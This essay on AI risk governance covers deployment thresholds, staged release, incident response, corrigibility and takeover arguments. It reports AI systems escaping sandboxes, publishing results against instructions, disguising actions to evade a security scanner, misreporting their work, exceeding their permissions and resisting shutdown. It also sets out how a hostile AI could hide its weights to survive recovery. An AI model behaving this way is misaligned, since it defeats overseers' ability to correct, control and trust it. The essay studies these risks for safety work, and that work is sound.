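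Other companies set different thresholds. In the 2025 versions that Stix and colleagues compared, one of Anthropic's thresholds was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Google DeepMind's was a model whose use had substantially accelerated AI progress. Stix and colleagues add that thresholds for single abilities rarely account for what several abilities could do together.

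In November 2026 Anthropic introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended 60 to 90 days. The 14-day wait restricts one of the uses that Stix and colleagues consider high-stakes, but two weeks is a short time to find a subtle fault.

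### Two models held back

Developers can also release a model to a few users first. In April 2026 Anthropic saw a leap in the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, so it gave the model only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them. In June Anthropic generally released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model.

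According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost much of its lead of several months by doing so. The delay gave defenders some time to repair their systems before the public got a comparable model.

Restricting who can use a model mainly guards against misuse. It protects less against misalignment, because a misaligned model could do harm even when a careful company uses it. But it does mean that fewer copies are running and that users are better able to notice odd behavior.

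OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra was more directly about misalignment. In September, after internal tests, the company scrapped its plan to launch the model in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026, according to the Reuters story in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

*OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint, reports that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but less honest than its immediate predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more inclined to carry on without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness" when a task gets difficult.

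If Jain is right, the persistence that customers want from an agent can also lead it to exceed its authority. The case also shows a limit of thresholds based on dangerous abilities. This release was stopped because of how the model tended to behave, which a test of its maximum ability might not have revealed.

### Limited use, a pause and a return

The best-documented example of learning from bounded use concerns an OpenAI model that could work alone for very long periods. It was the model that had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) recounts what happened:

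1. OpenAI let some of its staff use the model under monitoring.
2. The model misbehaved in ways that earlier tests had missed. In one case it had instructions to share a result only inside the company. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and published the result on a public website. In another, it disguised what it was doing to get past a security scanner while looking for other systems' private answers.
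3. OpenAI paused access.
4. It turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs. It also built a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can pause the session, and gave users a better view of the model's work.
5. It replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.
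6. It restored limited internal access. Several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

This is good evidence that limited use can reveal faults that testing misses. Earlier models stopped when they met a barrier, so tests designed for them were unlikely to show what a more persistent model would do. Judging each action separately had also failed, because a series of steps that each looked acceptable could be unacceptable as a whole.

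The evidence that OpenAI fixed the problem is weaker. OpenAI gave no catch rates, and its replay used the kind of failure it already knew about. Its low-severity category was also fairly broad, and included a missed command that would have killed every process the model had authority to stop. The command did no harm only because it timed out.

Some of the effects were also irreversible. OpenAI quickly withdrew the published result, which was fortunately harmless, but other people had already seen it, and six successive record-breaking entries in a public programming contest cited it.

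The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for pausing and publishing, but thinks it didn't fix the main problem. He thinks the model put its goal above its instructions, and doubts that forgetfulness was the cause. If he is right, repeated small repairs might leave that motive intact while the model gets better at evading the monitor. OpenAI can reply that it changed the training as well as the monitoring, and that the weeks since have gone well. But this model had openly explained that it was evading the scanner, and developers would learn far less from a model that hid its reasons.

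### Internal use before public release

None of this involved a publicly available product. The day after its report, OpenAI disclosed that other internal models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* quotes former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, who compared this to an aeroplane on a test flight crashing onto people who were not on board.

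Internal use involves fewer people, but those people may give a model unusually broad access. In the replay, the long-horizon model explored its user's other machines and tried and failed to enter other employees' machines. Internal models also help build their successors. Transformer reports that Claude wrote over 80% of Anthropic's internal code by June 2026, and warns that a model could quietly distort the experiments researchers rely on.

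A threshold that applies only at public release would therefore come too late for some of the most serious risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers only some internal use. The company's later *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) goes further, dividing a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each new stage. OpenAI now also monitors every internal deployment that uses tools.

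### Pressure to loosen the limits

The limits that make an agent safer often make it less useful, so companies have a commercial reason to relax them. In the earlier trial with office tasks, agents that had to ask for confirmation completed fewer tasks. Few people would pay for an agent that had to ask before every step. In December 2026 OpenAI opened its personal agents, Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Fortune reported that the agents can send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects.

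One way to limit an agent's authority is to grant it narrower versions of the same powers. For example, it can draft emails for its user to send and shop with a card that holds only $50.

Stix and colleagues still expect the pressure to overcome these limits eventually. They predict a "state of vulnerability", in which a capable system has enough access to cause loss of control as soon as it malfunctions or proves to be misaligned. Their argument is theoretical, and they attach no probability to it. If it is correct, narrow permissions delay that state, and preventing irreversible damage will later depend more on monitoring and emergency plans.

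### Who sets the limits, and who ignores them

Companies also write their own thresholds and can change them. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level, and to include tests that would give early warning, before it reached the third. In May 2025 it released a model under third-level protections without having done everything it had promised, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy in 2024 and that the current version defined the abilities that would trigger level four.

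Outsiders often can't check whether a company keeps to its limits. Tech Trenches makes this objection to Anthropic's 14-day wait, which exempts safety and security work and lets the company decide what counts as such work. Kumari also reports, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, that much of the testing still takes place inside the companies.

Still, employees, journalists and courts can hold a company to a published rule, and the law now requires some of these documents. In October 2026, Anthropic agreed to let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, assess its models and safety practices. This is better than self-assessment, though METR's access depends on Anthropic's consent.

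Competition gives companies another reason to relax their rules. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). If every company had such a clause, the least careful one could lower the standard for all of them.

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers agree not to exceed a certain level of capability until they could reliably monitor their models. One measure of capability would be perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts the next piece of text. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive cost of having paused alone. The proposal is still vague. According to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist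 Jakub Pachocki*, Pachocki named neither an initial limit nor a starting date. In September the companies had also signed an unenforceable accord at the White House, which President Trump called "morally binding".

A careless rival matters more for some harms than for others. A hospital's limits on its AI system protect its patients even if every other hospital ignores the danger, but they don't stop another company's system from escaping and causing a catastrophe that affects everyone.

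### Many small deployments

Limits that keep each deployment safe may not keep the total harm small. Suppose each user lets a shopping agent spend no more than $1,000. If a faulty update makes 1.4 million agents spend up to their limits in the same week, the losses come to $1.4 billion, the level at which Stix and colleagues start to classify an event as bounded loss of control. Refunds might recover most of the money, but they could not undo the harm from missed hospital appointments, which would add up across deployments in the same way.

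The copies are likely to fail together because they run the same model. Least privilege doesn't help much, since every agent may stay within its own permissions. But the developer can limit the loss to $14 million by sending the update to 1% of the agents first and stopping if they misbehave. It can also watch for unusual patterns across all its customers and cap their combined spending. Because it sees only its own agents, a regulator or an industry body would have to look for harm that builds up across several companies' products.

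## Stopping and recovering after a failure

Even an agent with narrow permissions will sometimes do damage, so people also need ways to notice the damage, halt it and repair it. In 2016, the AI researcher Tegan Maharaj thought people might avoid every AI disaster. In the talk *Disaster Preparedness for AI Safety*, Maharaj (2025) called that hope "charmingly naive" and urged the field to prepare for the disasters it expects. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), written for the American research organisation RAND, makes a similar case. If AI keeps causing damaging incidents, its value will depend on how much benefit remains after subtracting the losses from them.

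A response has four steps:

1. Detection: a person or a monitor notices that something is wrong.
2. Decision: someone with the authority to stop the system chooses to do so, usually on incomplete evidence.
3. Shutdown: operators stop the system and anything it has set off elsewhere.
4. Restoration: they remove the cause, repair what they can and bring the service back.

### What delay costs

Suppose a faulty agent does 2 units of harm an hour. Its owner takes 48 hours to detect the fault, 6 to decide what to do and 1 to shut the agent down, so the harm lasts 55 hours and totals 110 units. Deciding in half an hour, the time limit in OpenAI's halting rule, would prevent 11 of those units. Also detecting the fault in 2 hours would reduce the total to 7 units.

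Some failures grow, for example when an agent copies itself or corrupts other systems. Suppose the agent initially causes 2 units of damage an hour and this rate doubles every 6 hours. The total damage after *T* hours is then (12/ln 2) × (2^(*T*/6) − 1), or about 17.3 × (2^(*T*/6) − 1).

| Response | Hours until the harm stops | Total if harm is steady | Total if the rate doubles every 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
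| As above | 55 | 110 | about 9,930 |
| Decision in half an hour | 49.5 | 99 | about 5,250 |
| Detection in 2 hours | 9 | 18 | about 32 |
| Both improvements | 3.5 | 7 | about 8.6 |

The faster decision prevents a tenth of the harm if the harm accrues at a steady rate, but nearly half if the rate grows. Saving 5.5 hours at any other step would prevent just as much, because the total depends only on when the harm stops. Detection deserves the most attention here because it takes the longest. With both improvements, the harm stops before its rate can grow much, so the total is nearly the same in either case.

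*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) similarly concluded that, for coding agents inside AI companies, delays in monitoring and intervention can make an otherwise sound control measure ineffective.

### Noticing a failure and deciding to act

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapt a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. They propose watching for seven signs: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift in behaviour. Their warning levels run from 0 to 5. At level 0, nobody has observed any of these signs. Level 1 covers signs seen only in research, level 2 isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 a consistent pattern across deployments. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, concealment and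 measurable harm. At level 5, control mechanisms have failed and corrections no longer work.

They report that all seven signs have already appeared somewhere in experiments, academic research or products. The scale could help a government follow a trend over months, but it would not catch one faulty agent within two hours, which takes live monitoring of that agent. The top level would also come too late to be much of a warning, since by definition few ways to contain the harm would remain.

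People can know that something is wrong and still not know what to do about it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' institute ran two tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a crisis, and found a gap in people's understanding of what loss of control could involve. If people have to work out their response during an incident, they will probably need more than half an hour.

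*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) suggests, as a rule of thumb, taking an emergency measure once the damage reaches roughly what the measure itself would cause. This is reasonable for steady harm but risky for growing harm. Suppose a shutdown would cause 100 units of harm. In the doubling example, the agent has done that much harm after about 16.6 hours. If the owner waits until then and needs another 7 hours to decide and act, the total reaches about 246. The owner should instead compare the harm a shutdown would cause with the harm it would prevent, which requires forecasting how fast the harm will grow.

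### A system that accepts shutdown

A shutdown works only if the system accepts it or cannot prevent it. This was not much of a problem with older software, which could not consider whether to resist.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied how to design an agent that accepts being switched off, even though staying on helps with almost any goal. They set five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button:

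1. It shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to stop people from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to get the button pressed.
4. Any agents that it builds also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it does its normal task.

The obvious approach is to reward the agent for its task if nobody presses the button and for shutting down if someone does. Soares and colleagues proved that this fails if the shutdown reward is too low or too high. An invented case shows why. Suppose the task is worth 10, and an agent that behaves honestly has a 50% chance of being switched off. For a cost of 1 in task reward, it could hide a fault and reduce that chance to 10%. For the same cost, it could alarm its programmers and raise the chance to 90%. The agent's expected reward is:

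| Agent's behaviour | Shutdown reward of 5 | Shutdown reward of 10 | Shutdown reward of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 7.5 | 10 | 12.5 |
| Hides the fault | 8.6 | 9.1 | 9.6 |
| Alarms its programmers | 5.4 | 9.9 | 14.4 |
| Best choice for the agent | Hide the fault | Be honest | Alarm its programmers |

The agent will give up some reward to stay on if the shutdown reward is too low, or to be switched off if it is too high. In the second case, it might do real harm to frighten people into pressing the button. Honesty is the agent's best choice when the shutdown reward is between 7.75 and 10.25. If tricking people in either direction reduced the agent's reward by only 0.1, that range would shrink to between about 9.78 and 10.03.

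A reward of exactly 10 makes the agent indifferent to whether anyone presses the button. But an indifferent agent has no reason to keep the button working, and for a real task nobody knows the exact matching reward. Soares and colleagues could not show that any proposal meets all five requirements.

They also advise against penalising deception, because the agent would still gain from influencing its programmers and would look for methods the penalty's definition missed. They consider it unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators but can't. Many interim measures nonetheless prepare for such a system.

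*Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) takes the opposite approach by proposing to give AI systems the goal of being shut down. Such a system would have little use for power or a long existence. The proposal deliberately gives up the third requirement, which creates a danger of manipulation that the paper argues developers can overcome.

The proofs concern agents that maximise expected reward. Today's language models may not fit that description, but they sometimes resist shutdown. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list cases in which models bypassed shutdown mechanisms to continue a task.

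In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models. According to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control*, the models must never resist correction or shutdown. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* explains that a model should fail a task if it can't finish it without breaking the code. This rule is a sensible response to the persistence that makes some agents exceed their authority, since it puts obeying the code ahead of finishing the task.

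Microsoft's draft code of conduct doesn't show how to make a model obey it. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training when ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* described it. The company planned to revise it after six weeks of public consultation and use the new version to guide models from 2027. Even then, training a model on a rule won't guarantee that it follows the rule under pressure.

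### A system that cannot prevent shutdown

The alternative is to put the means of stopping a system beyond its reach. Gruetzemacher proposes that large power systems have a physical off switch that no hacker can bypass, and that restarting them require two people to be present. Robots would need regular cryptographic permission from a human-controlled system, and their hardware would check for it.

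Permission that expires is a more dependable way to stop robots than a stop command, because a hostile system that blocks messages from people also blocks the renewals the robots need to keep running. If each permission lasts an hour, the robots stop within an hour of the last renewal. Gruetzemacher applies the same principle to automatic cut-offs, which should disconnect the system if anyone tampers with them. The drawback is that an ordinary fault in the permission system also stops every robot, which could be dangerous in a hospital.

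An off switch also works only on machines the developer controls. When a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can refuse every request. But a downloaded copy keeps working even if the developer deletes the original, withdraws the licence or releases a corrected version.

Asking people to delete their copies of a model doesn't solve this, since nobody can check that they all have. Suppose 1,000 people hold a copy and each has a 99% chance of deleting it. The chance that every copy is deleted is about one in 23,000 (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰), and anyone who keeps one can supply everyone else again. Governments could make the largest models harder to run by restricting access to data centres, but smaller ones run on ordinary machines.

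A developer that starts by running a model on its own servers can still publish the weights later, but it can never recall the model once the weights are public. Somani and colleagues add that outsiders can modify open models with little oversight, so the developer may miss a failure it would have noticed on its own servers. Publishing weights does have real advantages, such as letting outsiders study a model and run it privately.

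### Anthropic's two models in June 2026

A government order in June 2026 tested how quickly a company could withdraw a model it ran itself. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. A few trusted organisations used Mythos 5 for cyberdefence.

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an order suspending access to its Fable and Mythos models for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. The Commerce Department issued the order using export controls, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone late that evening. Its other models remained available.

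A report by Amazon researchers led to the government controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The company trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless requests. The government let some American organisations resume using Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored access to both models the next day.

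The shutdown took hours and the restoration took 19 days. The speed of the shutdown is good evidence that a company can withdraw a model quickly, even one it says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. But this was an easy test for several reasons. The models did nothing to resist, and there was no sign of copies running elsewhere. They had been on sale for only three days, so few customers could have come to depend on them. The concern was misuse, so nobody had to work out whether the models themselves were hiding something.

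The decision to suspend access was the weakest part. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the danger. It argued that recalling a model over one narrow bypass would halt nearly all new releases if applied as a general standard. It still accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent legal process. Kahn reports that some observers saw the order as punishment for Anthropic's earlier disputes with the administration. That suspicion could make companies slower to cooperate in a real emergency.

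### Three kinds of emergency plan

Somani and colleagues focus on what governments and developers should each be ready to do. They want both to agree on a definition of loss of control and on signs for detecting it. Developers would write procedures for raising the alarm, rehearse them regularly and prepare rapid, flexible containment measures. Governments would consider compulsory incident reporting, protect whistleblowers and help keep model weights secure. These steps should speed up detection and decision-making, but the researchers warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

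Gruetzemacher concentrates on what to switch off. The scheme has three classes of response and distinguishes accidents from incidents in which an AI system is actively working against people:

| Class | If an AI system is working against people | If it is an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI against it | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, human checkpoints |
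| 1 | Cutting networks, denying it computing power, coordinating with other countries | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting national networks |
| 2 | Shutting down power and production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, cutting links across borders |

Automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt stock trading during a crash, are suited to accidents. They break the connections that let a problem spread, and people can reset them quickly. A hostile system can adapt, so Gruetzemacher recommends deliberate steps of increasing severity, each staying in force until people confirm that the threat is over.

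Class 2 would probably disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Gruetzemacher would reserve it for cases where AI is about to disempower humanity, and would require extremely confident verification and approval at the highest political level. Reaching that confidence may take longer than the emergency allows. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside the scheme, although detection accounted for most of the harm in the worked example. He also concedes that recognising the kind of incident under way needs more work.

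A third proposal, called safe fallback, would have people who rely on an AI service ready to switch to a simpler one. Suppose a company uses an advanced model to look for intruders in its network, and the developer learns that copies of that model are planning an attack together. The developer sends the company's requests to an older model, using settings that both sides have already tested, and human security staff provide extra checks. The company goes back to the advanced model once the developer has found and fixed the fault. Regulators could require such arrangements, much as they require hospitals to have backup power.

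The strongest reason for a fallback is that it makes people more willing to switch a suspect model off. Suppose leaving the model on would do 1,000 units of harm if the suspicion is right. If switching it off would do 100 units of harm, doing so is worthwhile only when the suspicion is more than 10% likely to be right. A fallback that reduces the harm of switching off to 10 units lowers that threshold to 1%, so the operator can act on much weaker evidence, and sooner. Maharaj makes the same point about human backups, and expects that without them people probably won't switch the model off, because too much money depends on keeping it on.

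A fallback model has to be both safe and capable enough for the job. An older model may have the same flaw as the new one, and a much older one may not be capable enough. Some uses can't tolerate even a few seconds' interruption, so their backup would have to be running already. Switching customers to another model also doesn't stop a system that has escaped to machines its developer doesn't control.

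The plans work best together. Rehearsals help people decide quickly, a fallback makes the decision less disruptive, and Gruetzemacher's scheme gives them stronger measures if the ordinary off switch fails. None of the three has been tested in a real loss of control.

### Restoring without restarting the failure

Turning everything back on can restart the failure. Gruetzemacher therefore adds a step between containment and recovery, in which people remove the threat while the restrictions are still in force. After an accident, this may be as simple as disabling the link that let several agents trigger one another.

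A hostile system is much harder to remove. Gruetzemacher imagines one that has split its weights among many people's phones and computers and left a small program to monitor the news. When the program detects that people are relaxing restrictions, it reassembles the system, which can now learn from its failed attempt. Replacing all the affected networks and computers would make it nearly certain that the system was gone, but Gruetzemacher thinks people are unlikely to accept the cost.

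Less dramatic failures raise a similar problem. If the owner in the worked example takes 48 hours to notice the fault, every backup from those 48 hours may contain corrupted records. The owner needs a copy from before the failure began, and must then separate the agent's later changes from everyone else's, as with undoing a single edit. Slow detection increases the damage and makes the repair harder. Gruetzemacher suggests that systems restart in a restricted "safe mode" while people check them.

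### Resilience, and whether society survives the first blow

Resilience is society's ability to absorb harm from any cause and keep working. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that resilience should be central to managing AI's risks. They favour a broad set of defences, of which alignment is only one, and call resilience the most neglected.

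The case for preparing for failures rests partly on the expectation that highly capable models will remain widely available. If they do, aligning one company's models or trying to keep dangerous ones out of the wrong hands will still leave people exposed to all the others. A hospital that can work without its computers has some protection against a misaligned agent, a criminal or an ordinary software fault, even if it doesn't know which it is facing or whether the model's weights are public.

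They also expect people and organisations to change more slowly than AI's abilities improve, which would leave time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies. Resilience is less risky, since backup power and food reserves are useful even if no AI disaster happens. OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* takes a similar position and describes technical alignment as "only one part of the puzzle".

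The main objection to relying on resilience is that a society can repair its networks and learn from an attack only if enough people and institutions survive it. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to change society slowly, which would make survival more likely. But this is a forecast, and a sufficiently capable hostile system might act before institutions have adapted.

Fast-growing harm also limits how much time resilience can add. If society can absorb 1,000 units of harm in the doubling example before it loses the ability to recover, it has about 35 hours to stop the agent. Doubling what it can absorb adds only about 6 hours, which is still too little if detection takes 48. With steady harm, the same improvement would add 500 hours.

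Gruetzemacher accepts that recovery from some failures would be impossible and offers no plan for responding to them. Instead, Gruetzemacher proposes keeping recovery possible by protecting power, robots and other essentials in advance with physical and mathematical barriers that even a superintelligent AI couldn't break. These barriers might also deter a hostile AI by making a takeover less likely to succeed, though Gruetzemacher notes that an AI expecting to be replaced soon might take the risk anyway. The proposal depends on defenses that are secure today staying secure against a superintelligence, and an AI that couldn't break the barriers might still persuade someone to open them.

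## The objection that one failure may be final

Any plan for recovery assumes that people will still have enough power after a failure to use what they learned from it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, thinks this assumption will stop being true once an AI system could defeat humanity. He argued this in 2022 and again in 2026, when he suggested calling it the problem of irretrievability.

### When the repair mechanism is what fails

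Yudkowsky's main example is the Viking 1 lander. By 1982 it had worked on the surface of Mars for six years, and its battery was wearing out. Nobody could go and fix it, so its designers had made it able to receive new software by radio. On 11 November, engineers sent an update to manage the battery better. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive anything, including a correction. The engineers tried to work out where the antenna might be pointing, but they never regained contact.

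The radio link made the lander easier to repair, but because the lander was on Mars, the engineers could do nothing once the link failed. Similarly, an AI's monitors, off switches and backups help with many faults, but not with one that disables them first.

Viking 1 was also an easier case than a misaligned AI system in one respect, because the lander wasn't trying to cut off contact with its operators. A hostile system would have a reason to attack its operators' means of correcting it first.

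### One attempt, in conditions nobody could test

Yudkowsky's argument goes roughly like this:

1. At some point, developers will run an AI system that could defeat humanity if it tried.
2. If that system is misaligned and does try, nobody will be left in a position to correct the mistake. Running it is therefore a critical try.
3. All the evidence gathered beforehand has to come from failures that people could survive, and so from systems that could not win.
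4. A system that could win has options that the earlier ones lacked. If it is misaligned and reasons well, it may have behaved while it was weak because misbehaving would not have paid.
5. The developers' reasons for thinking the system safe must therefore hold the first time they matter, in conditions that nobody could test.

He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. They may repay the ten dollars because they hope to be lent the billion.

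Even without an adversary, tests can miss a serious flaw. NASA's Mars Observer cost $813 million and went silent in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the physics and had earlier missions to learn from, and engineers understand valves far better than researchers understand the inside of an AI model. But NASA's tests on Earth had not reproduced the conditions of a flight that long.

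Yudkowsky grants in his 2022 list that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems. He expects that people could solve alignment with a century and unlimited retries. He would accept an imperfect system if it were powerful, useful and had less than an even chance of killing a billion people. His argument requires only that a sufficiently bad mistake would be fatal, not that every mistake would be or that a takeover would be sudden.

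### Which systems could win

A failure that would be final may still be unlikely. Carlsmith gives the example of taking a sip from a new bottle of water. If the water is poisoned, the drinker can't learn from the mistake, but hardly any bottles are poisoned. People also sometimes succeed at difficult things on the first attempt, such as the Moon landing, because they have practised in similar enough conditions.

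He places the critical try at the point where AI systems first gain a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to kill or disempower all humans if they tried. From then on, people's safety depends on what the systems choose to do, because they are no longer too weak to do harm. He distinguishes four kinds of advantage:

| Kind of advantage | How people would lose | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
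| Unilateral | One AI agent takes over without help from other agents | Keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single agent |
| Coordinated | Several agents agree to take over together | Relying less on AI agents to restrain one another, and blocking ways for them to coordinate |
| Short-term correlated | Many agents seek power in the same short period, without any agreement | Very little, since blocking coordination isn't enough |
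| Long-term correlated | Many agents seek power separately over a longer period | Noticing and correcting each case before the next |

Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single agent can ever take over. If they succeed, the first kind of critical try never happens. But this defence may create the second kind. If only agents B, C and D can restrain agent A, the four of them together may be able to defeat everyone else. Tools that aren't agents, and technologies that favour defenders, would reduce the need to rely on some agents to restrain others.

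As with layers of containment, spreading power among AI systems protects people only if the systems don't all go wrong together. Ten copies of the same model are likely to be either all aligned or all misaligned, so a takeover that needed all ten would be hardly less likely than one that needed a single copy.

Different models can also act together without planning to. Carlsmith suggests that a war might give many agents the same opportunity at once, or that one agent's visible bid for power might prompt others to join in.

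Yudkowsky replies that a balance among superintelligent systems also has to work the first time. He expects such systems to negotiate a bargain that suits them all and leaves people out. That prediction is uncertain, but he is right on the narrower point that spreading power changes what has to go wrong and doesn't provide a second attempt if the balance fails.

### Learning a lot and learning enough

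The alignment researcher Paul Christiano complained that Yudkowsky often blurs the claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they can't learn anything from experiments before then. Christiano accepts the first claim but expects to "learn a lot about alignment from experiments and trial and error". Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, adds that AI systems may start trying to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give researchers some chances to study and correct the problem.

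Yudkowsky's defenders answer that he never denied this, and that the question is whether people will learn enough. On Marks's point, Yudkowsky had guessed in 2022 that deception would appear about as early as the average problem of superintelligence. If so, around half of those problems would appear only after systems had begun to deceive.

Researchers can try to produce the problems of stronger systems early, in weaker ones. For this to work, they must foresee a problem, reproduce it in the laboratory, and find a solution that still works in the stronger system. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, they solve about 73% of the problems (0.9³). But if there are ten independent problems, the chance of solving all of them is only about 4%. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, that chance is about 74%.

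The example is pessimistic because it treats every unsolved problem as fatal. One good method might also solve several problems at once. The danger also depends on the kind of misalignment. A system that cheats clumsily on its tasks will probably reveal itself while people can still respond, whereas one that plans to seize power has a reason to wait until they can't.

The disagreement therefore depends on how well lessons from limited systems carry over to systems that could win. OpenAI's long-horizon model, described earlier, provides evidence for both sides. Tests designed for earlier models missed its persistence, so some lessons failed to carry over between generations. But the failure was survivable, the model openly explained what it was doing, and OpenAI used the episode to build better tests and monitoring.

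Nobody can safely measure this with a system that could win. Researchers could at least predict, before each new model, which faults it will have and which old remedies will still work. Repeated surprises would strongly support Yudkowsky's view, while a long run of accurate predictions would support Christiano and Marks, though the last step would still be larger than the ones before it.

### The arithmetic of repeated exposure

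Surviving the first critical try does not end the danger, because developers may then build something more powerful. If each deployment carries an independent 1% chance of final failure, the chance of surviving 100 of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Even a much smaller risk makes failure almost certain eventually if it stays constant and deployments never stop.

The result changes if people learn fast enough for the risk to fall. In general, the chance of surviving *n* deployments is (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*), where each *p* is the risk at that deployment. Starting from 1%, it works out as follows:

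| Risk at each new deployment | Chance of surviving 100 | Chance of surviving indefinitely |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 37% | 0 |
| Falls by a hundredth of its value each time | 53% | 37% |
| Falls by a tenth each time | 90% | 90% |
| Halves each time | 98% | 98% |
| Is 1% divided by the number of the deployment | 95% | 0 |

People have some chance of surviving indefinitely only if the risks from an endless series of deployments add up to a finite total. The last row fails this condition because the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … grows without limit. But it grows so slowly that the chance of surviving a million deployments is still about 87%. In practice, reducing the risk quickly early on matters more than what happens in the very long run.

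The 37% figure also depends on whether the risks are independent. If the 1% is the chance that an alignment method doesn't work at all, and all 100 deployments rely on that method, they succeed or fail together, and the chance of surviving all of them is 99%. Running another copy of a system that has proved trustworthy may add little danger, but a much more capable model is closer to a separate risk and could raise the danger again.

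### The case for not building such systems yet

Some people conclude that nobody should build AI systems that could win a conflict with humans until there is much better evidence that they would be safe. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe and controllable, and strong public support for building it. More than 50,000 people signed, according to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

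Carlsmith makes a more qualified case in a 2026 essay on capability restraint. He works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He argues that safety research takes time, and that if humanity survives in some realistic futures only by slowing down, then refusing ever to slow down means accepting death in those futures. He wants people at least to be able to slow down, and he calls creating that option "building the brakes".

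The option-value argument also has to count the harm from delay. About 0.75% of people die each year, and Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, at roughly 0.1%. Suppose safe superintelligence would end both. A further year's delay is then worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by more than a threshold somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future generations get. Carlsmith thinks alignment research could easily achieve that reduction each year for a few years, though perhaps not for decades.

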